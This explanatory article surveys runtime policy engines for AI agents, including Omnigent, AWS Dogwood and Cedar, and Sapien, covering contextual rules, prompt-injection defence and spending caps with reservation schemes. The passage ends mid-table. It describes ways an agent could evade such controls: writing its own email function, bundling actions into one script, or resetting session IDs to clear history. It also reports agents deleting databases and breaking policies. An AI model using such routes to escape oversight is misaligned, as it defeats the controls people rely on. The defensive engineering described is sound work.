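# Runtime policy controls for AI agents: spend caps, model routing and risk-based escalation

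## What is a runtime policy for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searching, writing files or sending payments, to complete a task. A runtime policy is a rule that software outside the model applies to each step before it happens. Companies use these policies to cap what agents spend, to choose which model handles a request, and to hold risky actions until someone approves them. Companies have reason to limit what agents can do. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, list cases in which agents emptied users' inboxes, deleted production databases and attacked outside infrastructure.

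### Between the proposal and the payment

For example, a shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer's ticket arrives, the agent's harness, the software that runs its loop, sends the model the task, the ticket and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to use one outside function with particular arguments. In this case, it requests a lookup of the customer's account. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then proposes another tool call, a refund of $140. The harness forwards it to the payment system and reports to the model that the money has been sent. The loop continues until the model declares the task complete.

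The model itself never moved money. It produced text, and the harness acted on the text. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, puts its controls at the boundary between the model and its tools because a model can reach the world only through the program that invokes them. Before the refund is paid, a program can read the proposed call and its arguments and decide what to do. A check that ran afterward could only report the payment. In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software company meshIQ, describes a rule that lets refunds below $100 through and holds anything above that for a person.

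In *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, a Databricks post about the company's own software, Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues give a policy four possible decisions: allow, deny, transform and ask. If the policy allows the $140 refund, the harness executes it as proposed. If the policy denies it, the payment system never receives the call. A transform decision changes the call first, for instance by cutting the amount to $100, and an ask decision holds the call until someone has decided. Other products use different sets of decisions. *Agentao* (2026) has only allow, prompt and deny, while Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* lists allow, deny, audit and block.

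Systems also differ in what they do after blocking a call. Sapien, the policy engine that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, returns the denial to the agent so that the agent can try another way. Its designers chose not to pass blocked calls to the user because this would shift the work of enforcement onto a human.

### Rules with and without a memory

The $100 limit is a stateless rule, meaning that it depends only on the proposed step. A contextual policy also depends on what has already happened in the session, which is the series of steps that the policy treats as one piece of work.

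Zaharia and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that pushes its changes to GitHub. The push is harmless after an afternoon of ordinary work on a feature. It is risky if the agent has also downloaded an untrusted web page, because the page may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted to get the model to obey it. The two pushes can have identical arguments, so a stateless rule has to treat them alike. Allowing both leaves the agent open to attack, forbidding both stops it from doing its job, and asking about both wears people out until they approve without reading.

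Sapien's main example shows what stateless rules can and cannot enforce. A user tells the agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A list of permitted tools can restrict the agent to reading transactions and sending money, but it would still let the agent send any amount to any account. Limits on the arguments would help, but nobody knows the right recipient and amount until the agent has read the transaction history. A rule that tracks earlier actions can require the agent to read the history first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in it.

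Tiffany and colleagues also measured how much memory adds. They assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely and checked whether a policy would still allow any successful attack. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, two sets of test tasks for agents that use tools. On Toolathlon, whose tasks are longer, lists of permitted tools ruled out about half as many. These are the designers' figures for their own system. A language model writes Sapien's policies afresh for each task, so the figures reflect how well it writes them as well as the value of memory.

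Dogwood, AWS's policy language for rules about a session's history, needs a running record of events, and InfoQ (2026) reports that evaluation can slow down as the record grows. The automated proofs that AWS offers for Cedar, its stateless policy language, also don't cover such rules.

### The policy function

In its general form a contextual policy is a function of two inputs with two outputs:

(d, s′) = f(s, e)

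Here s is the state that the policy has stored so far, e is the event that the agent proposes, d is the decision and s′ is the state that the policy stores for next time. Zaharia and colleagues describe writing a policy in just this way. For the code push, the state needs only two values, "clean" and "exposed":

| Proposed event | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | clean | allow | clean |
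| Push the code | clean | allow | clean |
| Download an unknown web page | clean | allow | exposed |
| Push the code | exposed | ask | exposed |

A stateless rule is the special case in which the state s never changes. Whoever writes the policy decides whether a person's approval should reset the state to "clean".

A policy's new state can depend on its decision as well as on the event. For example, a policy that keeps a running total of refunds should not count a refund it has just denied. *ActGov* (2026) therefore uses two functions: one produces the verdict, and the other takes the history, the proposed call and the verdict and produces the new history. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AWS handles the same problem in its session records by logging a completed action as a response and a denied one as an error, so a rule that looks for an earlier response never matches a denied action.

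Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, published a broader version in March 2026. With x for the proposed action, each of their policies is a function

π(A, P, x, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the path so far, which consists of every completed step with its input and output. Σ is the state of the organisation, which consists of facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read which class of data. The function returns the probability that carrying out x would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce that probability.

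One example policy guards against data leaks. Every data source has a sensitivity level, and an outgoing message's score is the highest level the agent has read so far divided by the maximum level. If the maximum is five, an email sent after the agent reads level-three data scores 0.6, while the same email sent at the start of a task scores 0. In another example, a bank must keep its advisory and trading sides apart, but two agents can together breach that barrier while each stays within its own permissions. The policy needs Σ because checking only one agent's path would miss the breach.

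The scores of all policies then go into one number, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

A separate function uses v to decide whether the engine allows the action, blocks it and ends the task, or steers the agent, for example by adding a hint to its context or requesting human approval. The organisation sets the thresholds to get as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a risk budget. Both parts of this goal are necessary, because an engine could avoid all violations by blocking every task.

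There are two reasons to be cautious about the formula. Four policies that each return 0.2 combine to 0.59, which may be enough to stop an action that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their open problems. The formula is also exact only if the violations are statistically independent, which is unlikely when the policies all react to the same outgoing email.

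Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It describes an engine from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with. The engine treats the scores as severity ratings, which nobody has yet calibrated against observed violations, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of a violation. For now, the framework is more useful for understanding what other controls do than for calculating risk.

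### Why prompts and access rights fall short

Most agents already receive rules in their prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" request. According to Kaptein and colleagues, such a rule is not a policy function. It changes the model's input, which makes some paths less likely, but if the model proposes a $140 refund anyway, nothing blocks it.

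*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent on a benchmark of airline customer service, with the airline's policy in its prompt. Of the agent's 353 calls that changed a booking or other record, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy. When a program checked each call, 3 of 116 (2.6%) did. The rate without the checker falls to 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation. The model had 26 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the 66.3% rate may not hold for the strongest models. The three researchers work for the company that built the checker.

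Other tests suggest that the effect of a written rule depends heavily on the model. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, but the rate for individual models ranged from 25% to 85%. Part of the problem was that applying the rules required facts about people and files that the model could not access. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of responses to security incidents, the same policy text lowered a GPT model's violation rate from 0.54 to 0.47 but raised a Claude model's from 0.36 to 0.87. Prompts are worth having, but an organisation cannot tell from a rule's text how often its agent will follow it.

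Enforcing a policy in code carries its own risk, because a program applies a bad rule as strictly as a good one. When Yu and colleagues had a language model translate a written policy into checks, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. This included the two lookups that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past the start. A model given the clause in its prompt would probably have interpreted it as intended.

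Fixed access rights do enforce a policy, but in Kaptein and colleagues' terms they are the crudest policy function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it is not, whatever the path. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a setup in which an agent working for a sales employee can retrieve only what the sales department may see. The databases check the employee's rights, so a planted instruction cannot widen the agent's access.

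Access rights don't account for what an agent has already read or done. An agent that handles refunds needs permission to issue them, but the same permission lets it issue a refund because of an instruction someone planted in a ticket. Similarly, reading a database and sending an email are both ordinary permissions, but an agent that has both can leak data.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. An agent reads a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction, then reads an internal file, then tries to email an outsider. Every call is of a permitted type. The paper's monitor, FORGE, records which earlier events may have influenced each later one, and it denies an external message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. It would allow an email that drew only on a public document. Yu and colleagues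 report that FORGE raised the share of successful trials on customer-service tasks from 58% to 98%. The trials covered only six selected tasks, so the result shows that the method can work but is only weak evidence of how well it would do elsewhere.

### Where a check can sit

A check inside the harness can cover local commands and files as well as outside services. But Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write and run code could, in principle, write code that bypasses guardrails in its own process. *ActPlane* (2026) moves the check into the operating system. There, the check can track effects visible to the system, but it cannot apply rules that depend purely on meaning.

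A gateway is a separate server that requests must pass through. AWS Greenlight, released in preview in December 2026, installs its rules at a gateway or around a sandbox. Because these rules are outside the harness, the agent cannot change or bypass them, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). A model provider can also check requests. Amazon's model gateway lets a company set permitted models and budgets by user, department and application, according to HeadTopics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개* (2026), a summary of a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap. A model gateway is a good place to track spending on models, but a refund appears there only as text. A payment network can refuse a charge because of its amount or payee, but it has no record of the web page the agent read beforehand.

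A check governs only what passes through it, wherever it is placed. AWS claims enforcement only for tool traffic that customers route through its gateway. Tiffany and colleagues explicitly assume that nothing can bypass Sapien, and Palumbo and colleagues require that the monitor intercept every action before it takes effect. In practice, an agent can bypass a check in several ways. An agent that can run code might write its own function for sending email instead of using the supervised email tool. It might also generate a long script and run it as a single step, in which case the policy is applied to the script as one event and not to the actions inside it.

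Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, where no action can run without the check, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine and could skip the call. Kyvvu's engine relies on agents calling it before each step, so by the paper's own distinction it enforces compliance only if the integration prevents agents from skipping the call. Basu adds that some agent frameworks offer no reliable way to intercept a tool call before it runs.

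Large companies face the problem on a bigger scale, because their agents run on several clouds and inside other vendors' applications, each with its own controls. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that companies will need to govern all these agents as one environment, but she does not think the industry has fully solved this (*Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I*, 2026).

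## What kinds of runtime policy exist?

Every runtime policy has a trigger and a response. The trigger is the condition that makes the policy act, and the response is what it then does to the step. In the shop's $100 rule, the trigger is the size of a refund and the response is to hold the refund for a person. The shop could change only the response by refusing large refunds outright, or only the trigger by holding the tenth refund in an hour.

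Six triggers and five responses are common. The table gives an invented rule for the refund agent in each combination:

| Trigger | Log | Deny | Transform | Change model | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action itself | Record every refund | Refuse refunds to foreign accounts | Cut a $140 refund to $100 | Send tickets with medical details to a model the shop runs itself | Hold refunds above $100 |
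| A count or rate | Flag the tenth refund in an hour | Refuse the fourth refund in five minutes | Merge further emails to a customer into one | Use a cheaper model after 200 requests | Hold the 50th email of the day |
| Accumulated spend | Report the day's total | Refuse refunds once the day's total reaches $3,000 | Cut a refund to what is left in the budget | Use a cheaper model once a ticket has cost $2 | Ask whether to go on once a ticket has cost $2 |
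| Data already read | Note that the agent opened a payroll file | Refuse outside email after a payroll file | Remove card numbers from replies after the agent opens payment records | Keep the rest of the session on the shop's own model | Hold a refund after the agent reads a stranger's attachment |
| A risk score | Report sessions that score above 50 | Refuse refunds once the score passes 90 | Save emails as drafts once the score passes 50 | Hand the ticket to a more reliable model | Hold refunds once the score passes 70 |
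| Departure from the stated task | Record calls unrelated to the ticket | Refuse access to other customers' accounts | Narrow a search to the customer on the ticket | Have a stronger model take over | Ask before opening another ticket |

"Accumulated spend" includes both the cost of running the model and the agent's payments to others. Many systems allow any step that sets off no trigger, but AWS says its gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits.

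Some of the usual names for these controls describe what triggers a policy ("cost-based") and others describe its response ("escalation"), so one policy can be both. For example, the cost policy in Databricks' Omnigent prompts the user to choose whether to continue once a session's spending reaches a set amount. A company that buys "cost controls" still has to find out what they do when the limit is reached.

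Researchers divide rules in a similar way. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) builds each rule from an event, such as a financial transaction, a condition, such as an amount above a threshold, and an enforcement. The event and the condition together form the trigger. The enforcement can be a request for the user's confirmation, or it can be a re-examination of the step by a language model, which amounts to escalation without a person.

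Triggers also differ in how exactly software can test them. Comparing an amount with $100 takes one line of code, while deciding whether a search is relevant to a customer's complaint takes judgment. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes fixed rules for clearly restricted behavior and a language model's assessment for ambiguous cases. In its example, an agent that writes emails to customers needs approval "after email is generated". A model reads the agent's activity log, finds an entry for a generated email and concludes that the condition is met. This lets people write triggers in ordinary language, but if the model misreads the log, the agent can skip the approval, a risk that a numerical threshold avoids. The example is only an illustration, and the paper does not evaluate it.

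### Why rules on combinations need memory

Some steps are dangerous only in combination. Zaharia and colleagues cite two well-known statements of this idea, programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" and Meta's "Agents Rule of Two". Both concern an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content and have the agent send the data out. Removing any one of the three capabilities stops this attack.

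Memory lets a policy rule out fewer harmless combinations of capabilities. A session can use or not use each of the three capabilities, which gives eight combinations, and only the one with all three is dangerous. To prevent it, a stateless rule has to ban one capability altogether. Banning outside communication, for example, rules out four combinations, three of them harmless. A contextual policy can store a yes-or-no value for each capability and refuse only the step that would make all three "yes".

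The order of the steps also matters. Suppose an agent reads a customer file, emails a supplier and then wants to open an unknown web page. The email has already been sent, so the page cannot influence it. A strict policy would still block the page, while a looser one would allow it but block any later email. Both prevent theft of the customer data, and the better choice depends on whether the agent needs the web or email for the rest of its task.

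The strict version is impractical for the refund agent, which uses all three capabilities on every ticket because it reads a message from a stranger, looks up an account and writes back. The shop would have to define "outside" more narrowly, for instance as anyone except the customer on the ticket, or choose a softer response than denial. Somebody also has to label the data, because the policy won't count a sensitive file that isn't marked as sensitive.

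Repeated actions can also be a problem even when each one looks fine. Zaharia and colleagues note that one email from a sales agent to a customer is normal, while thousands suggest a bug or a compromise. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that places a series of orders, each just small enough to need no approval, while nothing tracks the total. A stateless rule cannot catch either problem without also blocking ordinary emails and orders.

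### Omnigent: a separate record for each policy

Omnigent, which Databricks released in 2026 as open-source alpha software, is a "meta-harness". It wraps existing harnesses, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, so that a company can apply the same policies to all of them. ZenML's *Meta-Harness Architecture for Multi-Agent Orchestration at Scale* describes its two main components as a runner, which carries out the agent's work in a place such as a laptop or cloud sandbox, and a server, which stores the sessions and policies.

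When the agent proposes a tool call, the server intercepts it, runs each policy's function on the state stored for that policy and session, and saves the new state. Policies also receive tool results and the model's inputs and outputs, so a policy can react to the contents of a web page as well as to the request for it.

Each policy can access only its own state, which is kept separately for each session, so three policies running on two sessions have six records. This keeps a mistake in one policy from corrupting another's record, but it also prevents policies from sharing information. If the document policy records that the agent has opened a confidential file, the risk-score policy has to record the same event separately.

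The document policy covers Google Docs, Sheets and Slides. By default the agent can write only to documents that it created in the current session. An ordinary list of permitted tools could not express this, because it would have to allow or forbid writing in general. Users can also mark certain files as confidential, and the rule tightens when the agent opens one of them. A session might go as follows:

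| Proposed step | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Create a document called "Summary" | allow | New documents are open to the agent |
| Edit "Summary" | allow | The agent created it in this session |
| Edit last year's budget | deny | The file existed before the session |
| Read "Merger plan", marked confidential | allow | From now on, only confidential files are open for writing |
| Edit "Summary" again | deny | The edit could carry confidential text into a less protected file |

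The last denial follows the "no write-down" rule of the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal model of secrecy from the 1970s. Under that rule, anyone who has read secret material may not write to anything less secret. The policy is crude because it doesn't depend on what the agent writes, so it blocks correcting a spelling mistake in "Summary" as well as pasting in the merger plan. For the same reason, the agent cannot get around it by paraphrasing the secret. The policy covers only Google's documents, so a company that wants to stop the agent from emailing the plan needs another policy for email.

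Omnigent's intent-based authorization instead triggers when the agent departs from the stated task. The policy stores the user's first request and checks every later tool call against it. If the user asks for changes to a Google Slides presentation, the agent can read and edit that presentation, but the policy blocks attempts to use GitHub. A company can therefore give an agent many tools while limiting each session to the few required for its task.

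The approach is attractive as a defense against prompt injection because the user makes the request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. A planted instruction can change the model's behavior but not the stored request. The protection is weaker when the request is broad. "Update the figures on slide four" leaves an attacker little room, while "deal with my inbox" permits almost anything one can do with email. An injected instruction that stays within the task also gets through, such as one to put false figures on slide four. Users may also change their minds during a session, and a rule tied to the first request can then block work they want.

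Databricks' managed version of Omnigent is in beta and, according to the June 2026 documentation, supports only the built-in contextual policies. Companies that want to write their own policies need the open-source version.

### Dogwood: rules about the past

AWS instead extended an existing policy language, Cedar, which is stateless. The policy service in AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, used Cedar for its rules. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). In August AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions based on past events.

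A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a particular user or agent on a particular resource. A request goes through only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. Dogwood keeps this scheme. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the interpreter first checks the condition about past events against the session's event log, then adds the result to the request as an extra field, and Cedar evaluates the request as usual. Existing Cedar rules therefore still work unchanged.

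AWS documents four main operators:

| Operator | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| formerly within | Whether a matching event occurred in the time window | Has the agent looked up this account in the past hour? |
| since within | Whether an event occurred in the window and a condition has held ever since | Did a check succeed in the past five minutes, with nothing to invalidate it since? |
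| count | How many matching events fall in the window | Is this the fourth transfer in five minutes? |
| sum | The total of one field over the matching events | How much has the agent transferred so far? |

A rule that requires an earlier step can also be read as a count, because it blocks the call while the number of matching earlier steps is zero.

The log contains a request for every call the gateway authorizes, a response for each completed call, and an error for each denied or failed call. A rule has to specify which kind of event counts as a "matching event", because choosing the wrong kind can change the rule's meaning completely.

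AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* works through a rule against transfers to invented account numbers. In plain words, the agent may transfer money to an account only if a balance lookup in the same session returned that account's number within the past hour. With t for the time of the transfer, the rule permits it if there is a successful lookup at some time t′ such that

t − 1 hour ≤ t′ ≤ t and account returned at t′ = destination at t

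A transfer fails unless the agent has first looked up the receiving account. The company needs a second rule that permits the lookup, because a denied lookup returns no response for the transfer rule to check.

This rule stops made-up account numbers but not wrong ones. The lookup takes a customer's number and returns the account. If an attacker is also a customer, planted text could lead the agent to look up the attacker's account and then pay it, and both steps would satisfy the rule. To prevent that, the company would have to restrict the lookup to the customer whose ticket the agent is handling.

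Another of AWS's examples is a cool-down that prevents the agent from making another transfer for one minute after one completes. The rule must check the log for a response because, if it checked for a request, each new transfer would match its own entry and the rule would block every transfer. Checking for a response still leaves a smaller gap, since an agent can send a second transfer before the log contains a response to the first. InfoQ reports that AWS warns about parallel calls for rate limits, which involve the same choice between requests and responses.

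Dogwood's rules can fill fewer columns of the grid than Omnigent's. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), they allow or deny a call but never alter it. They also have no "ask" decision. A company can get a similar effect by denying an action until the log contains a person's approval, but another tool has to obtain that approval and the agent then has to retry the action. Rules can also run in a log-only mode, in which the gateway records their decisions without enforcing them.

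As of August 2026, AWS allowed up to 25 of these temporal policies per policy engine, each with up to three operators and a window of at most 24 hours. That is enough to block a simple version of the lethal trifecta. If all untrusted content arrives through one tool and all sensitive data through another, a rule with two "formerly within" conditions can forbid outside email once both tools appear in the log. An agent that works for several days is harder to cover, because the rule stops counting a sensitive file 24 hours after the agent reads it, even if the text is still in the model's context.

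According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add to Dogwood time windows tied to the calendar or the clock, rules about handoffs between agents, and rules about what must eventually happen. At present, a company can forbid an agent to close a ticket before notifying the customer, but it cannot require the agent to notify the customer at some point.

### When the record starts again

Each session has its own history, and the caller supplies the session ID, so a new ID starts an empty log. AWS says its rule of three transfers in five minutes is not a security control against a determined caller, who can reset the count by starting a new session. An agent may be able to do this too if it can write its own requests to the gateway, but not if a program outside its control sets the ID. The gateway's separate rate limits avoid this problem because, as AWS explains, they apply to a user's identity across every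 tool, model and agent behind the gateway.

The history is also lost when a company adds or changes a temporal policy. AWS ends all the engine's active temporal sessions, because the old records may not fit the new rules, and work can continue only in a new session with an empty log.

How much harm this does depends on how a rule uses the past. The lookup rule becomes stricter, because with no lookup in the log it blocks every transfer until the agent repeats the lookup. The cool-down becomes laxer, because an empty log contains no recent transfer to block the next one. A rule against outside email after the agent has read confidential data also becomes laxer. If the session restarts while the data is still in the model's context, the rule no longer blocks the email. Where possible, it is therefore safer for a contextual policy to require a past event before allowing an action than to forbid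 an action because of a past event.

AWS also combines the session ID with the user's identity, so two identities that present the same session ID get separate histories. This prevents one customer's log from affecting another's, but it means that rules cannot detect a combination of steps split between two agents with different identities, such as the breach of a bank's internal barrier that Kaptein and colleagues describe.

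### The price of memory

A major advantage of Cedar is that a company can analyze its rules mathematically. The answer to a request depends on the request alone, so software can check all possible requests at once instead of trying out a few. For instance, it could find any request that would let a junior employee issue a refund above $100. This kind of analysis is impossible for any set of policies that includes temporal conditions, which according to InfoQ is why AWS created a separate language instead of adding such conditions to Cedar.

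The loss matters because rules about the past are easy to get wrong. AWS's guide for an imaginary private bank, as published in August 2026, contains two such mistakes. The bank wants its agent to lose the right to trade after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser, but the rule as written permits trades only if the adviser has *not* been in contact during the last 15 minutes. Another rule should cap the total value of trades, but it adds up a field from the price lookups instead. A reader can find both mistakes by comparing the code with the text. A company's own policies may have no such text, and tests will find a mistake only if someone thinks of the right sequence of steps.

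A company might limit the loss by keeping as many rules as possible in plain Cedar. Rules about who may use which tool need no history, so the company could maintain and analyze them separately before adding the temporal ones. In general, this analysis would not prove anything about the combined set. But a temporal rule that only forbids actions cannot allow one that the Cedar rules deny, since a request always needs a permit.

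Memory also has to be stored, and AWS keeps the log for customers of its managed service. InfoQ reports that anyone who runs Dogwood independently has to provide trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers. They also need a rule for deleting old records, because a history of tool calls contains sensitive data. AWS first published an interpreter intended for exploring and testing the language, not for production, and has since released a separate local engine.

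### What has been measured

The published descriptions of both systems explain the mechanism well but contain little about results. Zaharia and colleagues show how to configure Omnigent's policies and what the user sees when one of them acts. They do not report how many attacks the policies stop, how much legitimate work they block or how often they interrupt people. AWS gives tables of decisions for its example rules, but these list what each rule should do rather than results from a trial with agents, and the bank in the longer guide is hypothetical.

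The closest measurements come from research systems such as Sapien. Its results suggest that contextual policies help in general. They don't show how well an employee's rule in Dogwood will work, because a language model wrote Sapien's policies separately for each task.

Companies can collect some evidence of their own. AWS's gateway reports how many milliseconds each temporal check takes, and log-only mode lets a company count the legitimate steps that a new rule would have blocked. This count can be inaccurate for rules that depend on earlier steps, because log-only mode lets through steps that the rule would have denied, and those steps can change its later decisions. Ordinary traffic also contains few attacks, so a log-only trial mostly measures how much a rule disrupts legitimate work.

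Public benchmarks fill little of the gap. *Agentao* notes that standard agent benchmarks measure whether the agent completed its task, but do not fully capture whether it stayed within its authority or whether risky steps were sent to a person for confirmation.

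## How does a cap on model spending work, and where does it fail?

A cap on model spending is a contextual policy that stores a running total of what an agent's model calls have cost. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, and output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. The harness normally resends the session's history with every call, so calls tend to get more expensive as a session goes on. An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill this way even if each call costs only a few cents. (Money that the agent pays to others needs its own limits.)

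Nobody knows exactly what a call will cost until it is over. A program can count the input tokens before it sends them, but the output depends on what the model writes. The caller can usually set a maximum output length, however, which gives an upper bound:

highest cost = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

### Reserving money before the call

A strict cap sets this amount aside before each call and corrects it afterward:

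1. The program estimates the call's highest cost.
2. It adds the estimate to what the session has already spent and to the amounts set aside for other calls still running. If the total exceeds the cap, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise it records the estimate as a reservation and makes the call.
4. When the response arrives, it settles the reservation, which means replacing it with the true cost.

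Suppose a session with a $10 cap has spent $9.40 when the agent makes two calls at once. Each call has 40,000 input tokens at $4 per million ($0.16) and can produce up to 8,000 output tokens at $20 per million ($0.16), so each could cost up to $0.32.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call arrives | $9.40 | $0.32 | $9.72 | allow |
| Second call arrives | $9.40 | $0.64 | $10.04 | refuse |
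| First call ends after 1,500 output tokens | $9.59 | $0 | $9.59 | return $0.13 |
| Agent retries the second call | $9.59 | $0.32 | $9.91 | allow |

As long as no call costs more than its reservation, the session cannot exceed its cap, because step 2 keeps the sum of spending and reservations within the cap and step 4 can only lower that sum.

If the program counts spending only after a call ends, it checks both calls against a total of $9.40 and allows both. At their highest cost, they would take the session to $10.04, four cents over the cap. That overrun is small, but twenty such calls at once could take the total to $15.80.

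Estimating the highest cost first does not solve this problem unless the program also reserves the money. Without a reservation, each of the two calls would calculate a total of $9.72 and pass. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, distinguishes a reservation from a "preflight" check, which rejects a call that cannot fit but sets no money aside for one that can. The program also has to check and reserve in one indivisible step, or a second call can read the total before the first call's money is reserved.

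The program also needs a rule for failed calls, because the provider may run a call and charge for it even if the connection drops after the program sends it. *Agent libOS* returns the reservation only when it can confirm that the call never started. If the call may have run and no better measurement exists, the system counts the full reservation as used. This wastes some of the budget but keeps the limit intact. *Agent libOS* applies the rule to resources such as tokens and calls, and its counters do not track dollars.

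Some products allow a small overshoot instead. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap for agents on the company's own platform. The platform compares a session's spending with the cap before each model request. A request that starts below the cap runs to completion, so a session with a 50-cent cap can stop at 53 cents. If agents work in k parallel threads, each can overshoot by one request, so the session can exceed its cap by up to k × r, where r is the highest cost of a request. This design needs no estimates and never blocks a request that would have fit under the cap. A company that needs a firm limit can set the cap lower by k × r.

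### Parallel agents and the race for the last dollar

The problem with simultaneous calls is a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of operations. It arises easily when an agent delegates work to several sub-agents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced it with three sub-agents that drew on one budget at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the program's estimate was 31 thousandths.

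| Program | Cap | Calls allowed | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the estimate, records spending after the call | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Reserves the estimate, with a lock on the counter | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Splits the budget into three equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Splits the budget into three equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The lock lets only one sub-agent use the counter at a time. A locked version in another programming language also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, though it used a shorter prompt. The model gave nearly the same output each time, so the repeated runs show that the mechanism fails reliably under these conditions, but they don't show how often it fails in practice. The unlocked program would have been safe with a cap of 69 or more.

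The third row shows why a cap shouldn't be judged only by how few overruns it allows. Each share was 20 units, less than the estimate of 31, so the program refused all three calls and no work got done. With the same money in a shared budget with a lock, one call was completed. Fixed shares are simple and prevent sub-agents from competing, but they can leave money with an agent that doesn't need it.

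Khan was mainly testing a library for Rust, a programming language whose compiler can prevent a program from using the same value twice. The library makes a budget such a value, so a program that tries to give one budget to two sub-agents does not compile. With an ordinary counter, the programmer has to remember the lock. The advantage is limited to shared budgets. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimator also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

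Khan also compared the library with five existing controls on an agent that kept retrying a failed task. All five exceeded a $0.02 cap in every run, while the library never did. Some of the five limited the number of steps, which is a poor substitute for a dollar limit because the cost of a step varies so much. In a related test on several models, spending under a step limit reached as much as 1,395% of the cap. The controls that tracked dollars checked only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. Khan built the library, and these tests all used retry loops, but the result follows from when each control does its check.

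Sub-agents that run as separate programs may each count only their own spending, which lets them exceed a shared cap. Microsoft encountered this bug while building TokenOps, a system that controls the cost of agent runs. A research agent and a summarizing agent worked on the same task with a $2 cap, but each process kept its own total, starting at zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. Microsoft fixed the bug by having both processes use one shared record.

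TokenOps can read the shared record before every call, but the trip across the network slows each call. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the shared record just after the call. This is faster, but the copy can be out of date, so parallel agents may again spend the same money twice.

### What happens at the cap

A soft cap is a spending level that triggers a warning or a prompt, and a hard cap is a level beyond which the policy blocks requests. Omnigent's cost policy uses both. At the soft cap, it prompts the user to choose whether to continue. According to Zaharia and colleagues, the policy blocks the expensive model at the hard cap until the agent switches to a cheaper one, so that the work can go on.

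For example, the shop could set a soft cap of $2 per ticket and a hard cap of $5. When a difficult ticket reaches $2, an employee approves more spending. At $5, the agent loses access to the expensive model but keeps working with a cheaper one. The hard cap therefore does not limit the ticket's total cost, since an agent stuck in a loop can keep spending, though at a slower rate. To limit the total, the shop would need another cap that covers every model.

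When a session reaches its budget, Anthropic stops all new model requests and pauses the session, keeping its history and files. The paused session accepts the results of work already under way but rejects new instructions. Work resumes automatically once someone raises or removes the cap. Pausing is better than ending the session, because ending a job that is 90% complete can waste everything spent on it. But somebody has to notice the pause and decide whether to spend more.

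TokenOps is designed to have the agent finish its task before the budget runs out. When about 80% of the budget is spent, one of its policies can instruct the agent to answer with the information it already has. Microsoft reports that, in a test of 27 runs, the system's controls together cut average spending from $0.068 to $0.014 per run, and the number of runs finishing within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The test was small, was run by the system's own developers, and provides little evidence about the quality of the answers. Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap cannot determine whether an answer is correct.

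### Which spending to add together

A cap also needs a scope, which determines the calls that count toward the same total. The figures here are illustrative:

| Scope | Example | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 8,000 output tokens | One extremely long answer | A loop of short calls |
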